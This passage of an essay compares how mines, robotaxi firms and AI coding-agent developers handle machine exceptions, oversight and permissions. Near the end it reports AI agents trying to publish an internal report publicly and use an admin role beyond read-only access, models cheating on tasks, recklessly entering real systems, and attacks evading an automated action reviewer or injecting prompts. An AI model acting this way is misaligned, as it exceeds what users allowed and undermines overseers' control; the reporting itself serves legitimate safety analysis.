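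Caterpillar has been working on a smaller change, which it was testing at a site visited by International Mining. A release of its fleet software exchanges information with the processing plant and accepts requests to change what goes into the crusher. Another machine can then supply a target that a person might otherwise have entered. The dispatch software still doesn't choose the target, but if many systems were linked this way, people could gradually lose track of where the targets came from.

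Some people in the industry want such links. In the magazine Mine, Lelio Di Martino of Nokia, which sells networks, argues that individual machines are now very capable and that the limit is how well a whole mine can coordinate its decisions. He proposes that all operations take part in a common decision-making process, which could mean anything from a shared screen to a program that runs the mine.

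Language-model assistants could make the same difference in a control room. An assistant that summarised alarms or wrote the shift reports that Chirgwin's controllers had to write by hand would let people help the machines with less work. An assistant would have open-ended agency if it accepted an instruction to keep the crusher supplied, then gave its own orders to dozers, trucks and maintenance crews. It is unclear whether any mine has gone beyond the first kind, but this is worth checking because language models have improved much faster than haul trucks.

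### Trucks that go around the rock

In September 2025, Komatsu and the Californian software company Applied Intuition announced a new platform for mining vehicles. Mining Magazine describes three features that relate directly to the exceptions in the table. Vehicles would plan a path around obstacles in real time, keep working if they lost their network connection or satellite positioning, and update the mine's map themselves, which would eliminate manual surveys.

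If all three worked, a mine could stop paying for many of its current workarounds. Trucks could drive around rocks, and a failed wireless trailer would no longer strand them. This counts against any prediction that mines will adapt their sites to the trucks indefinitely.

However, the platform was still some way from replacing the older system. In April 2026, *Software, autonomy partnership to drive truck modernisation* (Davies, 2026) still described what the platform "will provide". That month, Komatsu (2026) announced that it had commissioned its 1,000th very large truck with FrontRunner, the system it first sold in 2008. Applied Intuition (2026) also announced a plan that month to run driverless trucks at quarries owned by the building materials company Heidelberg Materials, starting with one in Australia. A quarry would be a useful test of Applied Intuition's claims, but the deployment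 was still only a plan.

All three features are skills. For example, designers can specify in advance when a truck may leave its lane to go around a rock, how far and at what speed.

Learned driving makes that specification less exact, because a neural network can produce a manoeuvre that no engineer wrote down, although its basic actions are still steering, accelerating and braking. According to Open Autonomy, learned models are essential in mining for recognising things, such as telling a boulder from a person, but much less so for deciding how to drive. The site says a well-tuned conventional planner can cover 99% or even 99.9% of mining operations, and learning is most useful for the rare cases that remain.

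If coverage means the share of time in which the planner can cope, a fleet of 25 trucks running around the clock at 99% coverage would spend a combined six hours a day in situations the planner can't handle. At 99.9%, that would fall to 36 minutes. Six hours would keep a controller busy for much of a shift, while 36 minutes might not justify building anything more ambitious. Open Autonomy promotes this technology, and its percentages are round numbers rather than measurements.

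Only one industry proposal clearly describes wider freedom for machines. InvestMETS's *Mining Autonomy 2.0 era takes shape* quotes an advocate of "swarm mining", in which 250 smaller machines would replace 70 of today's giant trucks. The advocate argues that today's driverless trucks bunch up and queue in unpredictable places because they all behave identically, whereas a fully autonomous truck could decide where to go and when, "within prescribed safety parameters".

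Whether this would be open-ended depends on whether the truck could make only narrow decisions, such as picking the least crowded of five excavators, or could also decide that the mine should dig somewhere else. The advocate wants to reduce congestion, and Hu's reasons for coordinating fleets also have a lot to do with queues and charging. If mining systems do become more open-ended, the main reason may be the value of running a big fleet well, and the cost of rescuing stuck trucks may be only a minor one.

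Patents point mostly toward specific skills. Cooper cites a GlobalData analysis in which the fastest-growing uses included site surveying, automated digging and safety systems. But GlobalData also highlights Caterpillar, Baidu and EquipmentShare for patents on coordinating fleets and planning tasks with neural networks, so large companies are at least exploring broader software.

### Why mines chose these responses

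Mines may have preferred site changes and specific skills for reasons other than cost. Safety law also favours machines that stop, keep their distance and do what people expect. After the Wilpinjong collision, the New South Wales regulator told mines to ask "why not?" about an additional safeguard, and to question relying on procedures where they could use a physical barrier or an engineered control.

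Law explains the stop buttons and separation distances quite well, but not the missing skills as well, since no safety regulator would object to a truck that slows down on a wet road. China offers a rough comparison. Hu says the government there sets targets, by region and year, for the share of mining that must be driverless. CiDi's trucks mix with far more staffed vehicles than early Australian fleets did, yet the company still describes trucks that follow a central plan. That suggests law affects how strictly mines separate vehicles more than how broad the trucks' goals are, though one executive's account of one company is weak evidence.

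Old technology is a stronger explanation. Manufacturers designed the first commercial trucks before 2008, when computer vision was much worse, and a truck that can't identify an object should stop for it. The features Komatsu and Applied Intuition announced are what one would expect if mines had been compensating for weak software. On this view, some of the workplace changes were temporary, and mines will make fewer of them as trucks improve. Better technology could also make open-ended systems practical for the first time, so mines' choices in 2015 are poor evidence of what they will want in 2030.

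The small number of suppliers can also favor workplace fixes, because the people with the problem can carry them out themselves. A mine can grade a road this afternoon, but it has to wait for the manufacturer to change a truck's software. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's interviewees expected to wait a long time even for improvements to control room displays. At the Northparkes mine, dust on the cameras and scanners kept stopping the underground loaders. While the designers were still looking into ways to clean them on board, the crews worked out how to dump water on them.

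At Northparkes, the manufacturer kept experts on site, and operators gave them an ongoing list of improvements they wanted. The loaders soon had a wheel-slip warning and automatic brakes that prevented them from hitting the walls. More competition could make suppliers respond faster elsewhere too, although some newcomers are working with the established manufacturers instead of competing with them. Heavy Equipment Guide reports that Komatsu formed a partnership with the start-up Pronto in August 2025 to automate quarries in North America. So far, suppliers that respond faster have delivered more skills, which fits Drexler's expectations better than Gwern's.

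The remaining explanation is that a mine's owner controls the site. This control helps most at a new mine, where engineers can design the roads for driverless trucks from the start. Open Autonomy points out that most mines already exist and have to add automation without stopping production. An industry consultant told E&MJ in 2019 that most driverless fleets until then had worked at mines designed for them, and that most future ones would not. If site changes cost much more at older mines, their owners should be willing to pay more for capable trucks, and the trend toward mixed fleets is consistent with that. But even an old mine has one owner who can close a road, ban a vehicle or retrain every driver, so comparing mines can't show what developers would do without that control.

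## Whether the mining pattern holds on public roads and for software agents

Robotaxi companies don't own the streets, so they can't regrade a road, ban other vehicles or make every driver log on at a gate. Companies that use AI agents to write software control much of the environment the agents run in, but they give the agents far more varied work than hauling ore. If mines kept their machines narrow only because they own their sites, we would expect developers in these two industries to have responded to costly exceptions by giving their systems more freedom.

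| | Driverless mines | Robotaxis | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the surroundings | The mine's owner | Cities, police, road crews and other road users | The customer, except on outside websites and services |
| Variety of exceptions | Mostly a few recurring causes | Wide, but nearly all about driving or passengers | As wide as the tasks people set |
| Cost of a stop | Lost haulage, sometimes a blocked ramp | Stranded passengers, sometimes a blocked street | Mostly delay |
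| How fast a person can help | Seconds from a screen, longer if someone has to drive out | Seconds for advice, longer if someone has to move the car | Seconds if the user is watching, hours if not |

### How a person helps a robotaxi

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a person to work with a distant car. In remote monitoring, the person only receives information. In remote assistance, the person helps the car make a decision, but the car does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over the network.

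A short signal delay matters a lot to someone steering a car remotely, but hardly at all to someone judging whether a lane is closed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the company's US staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 30 mph, a car covers more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only advise, and that a lorry that gets no answer will do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo said its agents suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car checks that path against its own sensors. It described one car that delayed following a suggestion because a cyclist was about to cross the path. Tesla was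 the exception in saying that its staff can drive a car directly, as a last resort and at up to 10 mph, so that nobody has to go out and move it.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but not all the cars were in service at once. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour around the clock. If a car in service averaged 12 to 16 mph, including time stopped at lights and kerbs, then 1,500 to 2,000 cars were in service on average, and each agent covered 21 to 28. This is close to the mines' 25 trucks per controller, though mine controllers have many other duties.

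Saving wages is as weak a reason to remove these people as it was in the mines. On the same assumptions, 70 agents do the remaining work of 1,500 to 2,000 drivers, so removing the agents too would eliminate less than 5% as many jobs as removing the drivers. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, presumably for lower pay, which is another way to make human help cheaper.

Robotaxis still need cleaners, mechanics and people to recover them. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which modelled robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%. In the same study, annual mileage and the share of the day a car was in productive use had the largest effects on competitiveness, so a stuck car may cost its owner more in lost rides than in wages for the workers who recover it.

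We can't say how often the cars need help, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did say that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

Staffing figures don't show how often Waymo's cars need help either. The company's 400,000 weekly rides come to about 34 per remote agent per hour. If agents spent half their time on requests lasting 30 seconds, they would answer nearly two per ride. If they spent a tenth of their time on requests lasting five minutes, they would answer one for every 28 rides.

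Better software can make remote help quicker as well as reduce the need for it, even if the car still waits for a person's decision. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide up to four simulated cars at once through road works, with two minutes to clear them all. Dragging out a path with the mouse took at least ten inputs per car at the normal zoom level, placing points took seven, and choosing among paths the car proposed took three. Participants preferred the last method. They could handle several requests at once, but not as well as one.

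A person's advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, because the car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Stopping in the wrong place

A truck that stops on a haul road mostly costs its owner money, but a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane gets in other people's way. When a car can't safely continue, it enters what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", usually by slowing down, pulling over and stopping with its hazard lights on.

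*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which driverless cars caused problems by stopping. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away. The cases come largely from news reports and public hearings, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Tandon and colleagues want cars that understand a police officer's gestures and spoken instructions, and remote staff who can guide a car out of the way. Both changes would make the cars easier for people to direct without requiring the cars to have wider goals.

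A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and the spike in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

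A shared pool of agents normally keeps waits short. In the queue model used earlier for mines, when one controller is busy 80% of the time, four in five stopped trucks have to wait. If 70 agents shared one queue at the same load, only about one request in 21 would have to wait. But these figures depend on requests arriving independently, and in a blackout they arrive together. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out. An agent helping one car at a time could get a car ready to drive while another still blocked its way.

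Waymo then updated its cars to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. Gwern's argument predicts this quite well, since human help had become the slow step and Waymo reduced it. But the cars gained discretion over only one manoeuvre, which engineers could specify in advance, so this was a new skill rather than open-ended agency.

### Waymo leaves the freeway

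On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

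The order covered only California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo still provided more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem earlier in 2026, when it suspended freeway service and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It began restoring freeway rides in late July, but the cars kept entering closures.

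When a new skill proved inadequate, the company narrowed its operating domain. A firm can't fence off a public road, but it can keep its cars off that road, which gives it some of a mine owner's control. Its control is weaker because road works can also appear on the streets where the cars still run.

The closures also show a limit of the argument about bailout costs. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one doesn't stop or call for help, so the cost of remote staff has no effect on this kind of mistake. In California, the regulator applied the pressure, and it pushed for less freedom for the cars.

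### One general model for many kinds of surprise

A software agent is a program built around a language model. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and checks the results until it finishes or gives up. Suppose someone asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find and fix whatever is making a web page load slowly. The agent decides what to measure, what to rule out and which files to change. Nobody listed those sub-goals in advance, so the agent already has more freedom than any truck or dispatch program in the mines.

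The variety of problems is the best argument for building agents this way. The mines had a handful of common problems, such as wet roads and lost networks. A coding job can stall because a library has changed, a password has expired, two tests contradict each other, or the person who set the task wasn't sure what they wanted. Writing a separate skill for each case could easily take more time than it saved, while a general model can attempt all of them with little extra work. Bostrom's point about the variety of tasks is therefore much more persuasive for software agents than for haulage.

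The history of software agents gives less support to the idea that rescue costs pushed developers toward generality. Developers trained models on enormous amounts of text, found that the models could do many different things, and then built agents around them. They didn't start with a narrow coding tool and give it more freedom each time someone had to rescue it. Companies and users now decide how much of the models' broad ability to permit.

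At least at first, users gave software agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang", according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy.

The concentration in software development fits the idea that agents spread first where someone controls the workplace and can undo mistakes. But programmers also build these tools and tend to try them early, which could produce the same pattern. The study dates from Claude Opus 4.5, several versions ago, so the gap between software and other fields may have narrowed.

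### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before taking an action that might cause harm. This is a kind of remote assistance, except that the helper is also the customer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules, most of them very broad, for approving commands automatically. Each approval takes only a few seconds, yet people still took steps to avoid it. This is probably better evidence than anything in the mining record for Gwern's argument, including the prediction that people who approve a machine's suggestions all day will stop reading them.

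Anthropic tested how carefully people read the requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

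A classifier that reviews each action before it runs blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The gap is so large that its direction is hard to doubt, but the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the product. The reviewer also does worse against deliberate attacks. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past it, the reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

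In August 2026 Anthropic made this reviewer the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode. Anthropic's reviewer mainly blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user must approve actions by hand again.

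Having software handle routine approvals and leave the rest to people is mostly the second of the four responses, making help cheaper. Garicano's help desk divides work in much the same way. The agent works longer between interruptions, so it has more autonomy, but its task is no broader.

Much of the benefit of letting a software agent act without approval comes from not having to wait for the user. Suppose a six-hour job includes 60 requests for approval. A user who answers each within ten seconds adds at most ten minutes to the job. A user who goes to bed after the first hour may find in the morning that the agent stopped at the next request and did nothing all night. A stopped agent doesn't block a road as a stopped car can, but it can easily wait eight hours for an answer.

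Anthropic found that customers using the automated reviewer completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). The reviewer may account for only part of the increase, because keen users may be the first to adopt it.

People scrutinize bigger decisions much more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but 3% of individual actions. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a different approach, and doesn't imply that the plan was dangerous. Even so, the difference suggests that people have more to contribute to deciding what the agent should do than to checking each step. This fits Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions. Developers could have people approve the plan and software check the steps, which would take less of people's time and make their help more useful.

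### The cost of checking the result

Agents also need less rescuing than they used to. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

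Although the agents' success rate doubled, the share of tasks they failed to complete alone fell by only about 30%, from 77% to 54%. If OpenAI's researchers handed over 43% more tasks in October than in March, just as many tasks would have needed a person as before. They may well have handed over far more than that, since the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

Software agents can also complete a task but do it poorly. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported that none of the models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled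 to pick out the key findings.

These failures are harder to manage than a stationary truck. A stopped truck is visible on a screen, but someone has to read a report carefully to tell whether it buries its main finding. When an agent stops asking for human help, some of that help moves to the end of the job instead of disappearing.

Suppose the agent succeeds 46% of the time on a task that would take a person three hours, checking its work takes 30 minutes, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. The task then takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1, hours of human time.

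| Agent's success rate | Time to check | Average human time | Saving on three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 30 minutes | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 46% | 30 minutes | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 46% | 15 minutes | 1.9 hours | 38% |
| 46% | 90 minutes | 3.1 hours | None |

Cutting 15 minutes from the check saves as much as raising the success rate by about eight percentage points. Developers can therefore make the agent better or make its work easier to check, for instance by having it run tests and show the evidence for each claim. In practice, the savings could be larger than in this example, because a failed attempt may still be useful and people don't check everything.

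Automated review may be less useful for judging quality than for catching dangerous commands. Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but judging whether an analysis has missed the point seems to require much the same ability that the model lacked when it wrote the analysis.

### Whether agents that ask less break more rules

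A truck stops when it can't continue by its normal rules, but a software agent often tries something else. That is a large part of an agent's value, but it can also lead to harm that nobody asked for. An automated reviewer blocked Claude's actions in two cases inside Anthropic. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

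Soares's argument fits these cases well. An agent that gets past obstacles in general has to work around some of them and respect others as limits, and a failed upload and a security rule can look alike to it during a task. A reviewer that blocks an action and leaves the agent to find another route relies on the agent to tell the difference. The cap on repeated blocks is a sensible precaution. It is more useful than the Wilpinjong dozer's limit of 12 passes because it is triggered by signs of trouble rather than by the amount of work completed.

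Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Even so, an agent that asks fewer questions doesn't necessarily improvise more. Gray Swan, a security start-up, measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

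| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, but Fable cheated five times as often. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight. The two strongest models in this table cheated least, whereas the strongest would cheat most if rule-breaking came with the ability to work alone. Training and design evidently make a big difference. The tracker doesn't measure how often each agent asks for help, though, so it can't show whether a given model would cheat more if its developer trained it to ask less. Even a low rate matters at scale, since a rate of 0.8% means cheating in 80 of every 10,000 runs.

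Anthropic has somewhat more direct evidence from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. In these sessions, asking people fewer questions went with less unintended harm. But a model did the grading, and the people who kept manual approval may have been doing different work, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment. It also compares two kinds of supervision, so it doesn't support removing supervision altogether.

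### Fences made of software

A general model can therefore be the cheapest way to handle varied exceptions while the developer still controls where it works. In some ways, that control is easier to maintain in software than in a mine. A company can let an agent change anything in a copy of its code, then use human review or tests to choose which changes to keep. It can undo most mistakes. It can also set up the same restricted workspace for a thousand agents at very little cost, whereas every haul road in a mine needs its own grader to maintain the surface.

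Adobe, for example, uses Claude Code agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages. The content varies greatly, and the errors probably do too, but the agents submit their finished work as a pull request for an engineer to review. They have a lot of freedom in how they fix a page but very little in what gets published. This arrangement depends on the agents working on a copy of the pages, and a mine has no such copy.

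The developers used a general model, as Bostrom's argument predicts, but they surrounded it with permissions, tests and reviewers. This counts against the simple form of the claim that exceptions lead to open-ended systems. Floridi's idea of enveloping suits a very capable machine as well as the stupid ones he had in mind.

A software agent is harder to fence in when its work, such as booking travel, negotiating with suppliers or researching a market, requires websites and services that its owner doesn't control. It also can't undo a sent email. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page to hijack any agent that reads it, which is called prompt injection. Because attackers study the agents they target, a list of known exceptions goes out of date faster than it would in a mine, where rocks don't adapt to a truck's sensors.

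Here too, developers have found partial remedies without widening the agent's goals. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models running with the automated reviewer, and none succeeded. 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. Both companies have since released newer models, and attackers will have changed their methods too.

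Owning the workplace therefore matters, but less than the evidence from mines alone would suggest. Waymo doesn't own the roads it uses, yet it still dealt with stuck cars by using remote staff, adding specific skills and narrowing the conditions in which its cars drive. Software developers could have built a separate narrow tool for each job, but most chose a general model and restricted what it could do. The variety of the work seems to explain that choice better than ownership does.

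A coding agent's limits are also much easier to remove than a driverless truck's. The truck is narrow by design, and Komatsu would need years of engineering to produce one that could reorganise a shift. The agent is limited largely by its permissions, and by June 2026 users were starting a quarter of their interactive sessions with the permission checks off.

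## What this means for keeping AI agents narrow

A limit that a user can switch off in a second will last only if it costs little to keep or a lot to remove. Mines kept their driverless trucks to narrow tasks partly because nobody sold a truck that could do more. Anyone can rent a broad AI agent, so an owner who wants a narrow one has to keep choosing it over broader ones.

### The price of an economy without agents

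*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what a whole economy would lose by restricting AI. Its growth model compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never fully replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many copies as their computing power allows. Sytsma ran the model from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how much computing power one AI worker needs.

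Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, and by 2045 it was between three and four times as large. Sytsma calls the faster growth unsurprising. In models of this kind, growth is driven by new ideas from researchers, and Tool World is defined so that the supply of researchers is tied to the human population. Tool World did better in about 2% of runs, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

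The averages come from skewed results. A steady lead of 3.8 points for 20 years would make one economy only about 2.1 times the size of the other. The reported ratio is higher, presumably because Agent World grew several orders of magnitude larger in some runs. The median lead was 2.6 points, which compounds to a ratio of about 1.7. At that ratio, an economy that refused agents would produce about 40% less in 2045 than it could have, a huge loss but much smaller than the headline figure implies.

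Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want without harmful side effects, and that the transition has no major costs, so the figures are an upper bound on the benefit. To make up for the lost growth, Tool World would have to provide other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. If all future output is worth 50 times a year's GDP, the value of a constant income at a discount rate of 2%, Tool World would make up for the lost growth by cutting the chance of losing all that output by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. People who accept all the model's numbers may still disagree about what to do because they disagree about how dangerous agents are.

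The model's bigger drawback as a guide to narrow agents is that neither of its worlds includes a driverless truck. The truck replaces a driver, which Tool World doesn't allow, but it isn't an Agent World system because it can do only one job. The two worlds differ both in whether AI may replace people and in whether it is general. Narrow agents can capture some of the gain from replacing people, as they did in the mines, so 3.8 points overstates the loss from keeping agents narrow, perhaps by a lot.

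Society probably loses the most from keeping AI agents narrow in research, which is among the most open-ended kinds of work. Economies in which AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce grew at least 25 points faster than Tool World, while partial use brought much smaller gains. Society might lose fairly little by limiting agents to narrow tasks in haulage or bookkeeping, but a laboratory that wants AI to run its own research programme would give up a great deal.

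### Mining rules for software

By 2015, mine operators, equipment manufacturers and Western Australia's mining department had together written a code of practice for driverless mining. They also held a workshop with the committee then drafting the international standard ISO 17757 to keep the two documents consistent. The standard, published in 2017, sets safety requirements for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and for the systems and infrastructure around them, including the wireless network.

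When the Department of Mines and Petroleum issued the code, a mine could depart from it by meeting an equal or higher standard another way. But a court could treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, so a mine that ignored it took a legal risk.

One of the closest equivalents for AI agents is the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft AI wrote only for its own models. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on it in September 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the company doesn't yet train models on the draft and that a revised version will guide development from 2027. The draft describes itself as a north star and doesn't guarantee how current models behave.

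A truck's operating domain is a map with lanes on it. An AI agent's would be a list of the accounts it may open, the data it may read, the actions it may take and the most money it may commit. Enforcing the list is harder than writing it. The mining code ranks controls that remove a hazard above controls that rely on people following procedures. By the same reasoning, an agent without the payroll system's password is safer than one that has the password but is told not to use it. Withholding the password also works when the agent doesn't notice that it has left its domain, as happened when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

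Microsoft's draft contains both kinds of control. Hennis describes a clause that gives models only the system access they need. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that models must work within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their own goals. The clause on goals nearly bans open-ended agency, but it works only if the model obeys it.

Safe stopping takes more design in software than in a truck. An agent that halts halfway through moving 10,000 customer records may leave half of them in each system, so the safe response might be to undo the whole batch. Robotaxis that stopped in the way of ambulances also did harm by stopping. Microsoft's draft code goes further than a truck's default of stopping, because it says a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, even when the model could finish.

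That clause would apply to an agent that responds to a failed upload by using a public website instead. It would probably also be unpopular, because the customer sees an unfinished job that a less scrupulous model would have completed. Hennis sensibly suggests warning the service desk before users complain.

The mining code doesn't cover remote operations centres, although controllers now supervise many of the trucks from them. Rules for AI agents shouldn't repeat this omission. The owner of AI agents can also tie the number running to the number of people on duty. Mines mostly lack this option, because a stopped truck can block a road, whereas an agent's job can be held back before it starts without blocking anything. If each agent asks for help twice an hour and each request takes three minutes, one person can support five agents and keep half their time free. Three people can support 15,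 and when one of them goes home, the scheduler can hold back new jobs until only ten agents are running.

Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. An accounts agent could resume unexpectedly, as the two trucks did while workers were boarding them. If it lost its connection to the bank and a clerk paid the urgent bills by hand, the agent could pay them again when the connection returned. Microsoft's draft requires an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work, and a model that reaches it may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. This resembles a truck's suspended mode. But a brief loss of connection might not meet that condition, so an owner would need a separate rule for interruptions.

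Changes to the system need testing too. Under the mining code, manufacturers should supply test procedures and tell the mine operator about any remaining risks, and the operator should seek advice if it modifies a component after commissioning. An AI agent can change without any action by its owner, because the supplier may replace the underlying model. The owner could keep a file of past exceptions and run each new version on all of them. If 500 cases produce no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.6% (3 divided by the number of cases). This holds only if future cases resemble the old ones, and unforeseen contingencies may differ from them.

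Incident reports would take AI companies little effort to write, though they might be very embarrassing. The mining code calls for operators to record and investigate incidents with the manufacturer and to report them to the department. An equivalent report for an AI agent would give the task, the agent's permissions, what the agent did and what stopped it. It should also give the number of routine requests for help over the same period, which the mining summaries leave out.

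### Broad knowledge with few permissions

Narrow permissions don't make a general model narrow, because it still has all its abilities. A haul truck can't write a contract or search a network for passwords, however badly someone configures it. A general model that processes invoices may well be able to do both, and only its permissions prevent it. A mistake in those permissions exposes everything the model can do. Someone could also hide an instruction in a supplier's email and use the model's full range of abilities for their own purposes.

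Training a small model only on invoices would make it narrow in much the same way as a truck, but it would understand less of any unusual document. It would stop more often and be less useful to the clerk who came to help. The cost of human help therefore pushes companies to give agents broader knowledge, which doesn't require broader permissions. An agent can use everything it knows about contract law to explain a strange document to a clerk without having permission to sign anything.

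The distinction between what a machine understands and what it is allowed to do is hard to see in the mining record because the early trucks had very little general knowledge to restrict. The distinction also makes the pressure on owners easier to manage. They can get most of the understanding they want while keeping the list of permitted actions short, as long as they enforce the list outside the model.

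Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues would go further and remove agency from the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other answers questions using those theories and tracks how uncertain they are. The system would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated risk is too high.

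When the Scientist AI is used as a research assistant, it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, so Gwern's objection that human overseers are slow applies to it. Using it as a guardrail avoids that objection, because no person has to read each answer. But a guardrail has to be paired with an agent, so this use makes agents safer without replacing them. A short program that acted on the Scientist AI's answers could also turn it into an agent. Even if the model's design is safe, controls are still needed on what people connect it to.

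Microsoft's position is less radical. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI says it aims for very advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and lack high degrees of autonomy. However, the clauses that Hennis and Gibson describe restrict the models' actions without restricting their knowledge, so an MAI model that fully follows the draft could still be a general model with narrow permissions.

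### Rivals, teams of agents and tired reviewers

A company that sells limited agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hennis points out that Microsoft's draft applies to Microsoft's own models but doesn't extend to other companies' models just because Microsoft hosts them. If the draft's limits keep an MAI model from finishing a job, the customer might be able to give the job to one of those other models without changing suppliers.

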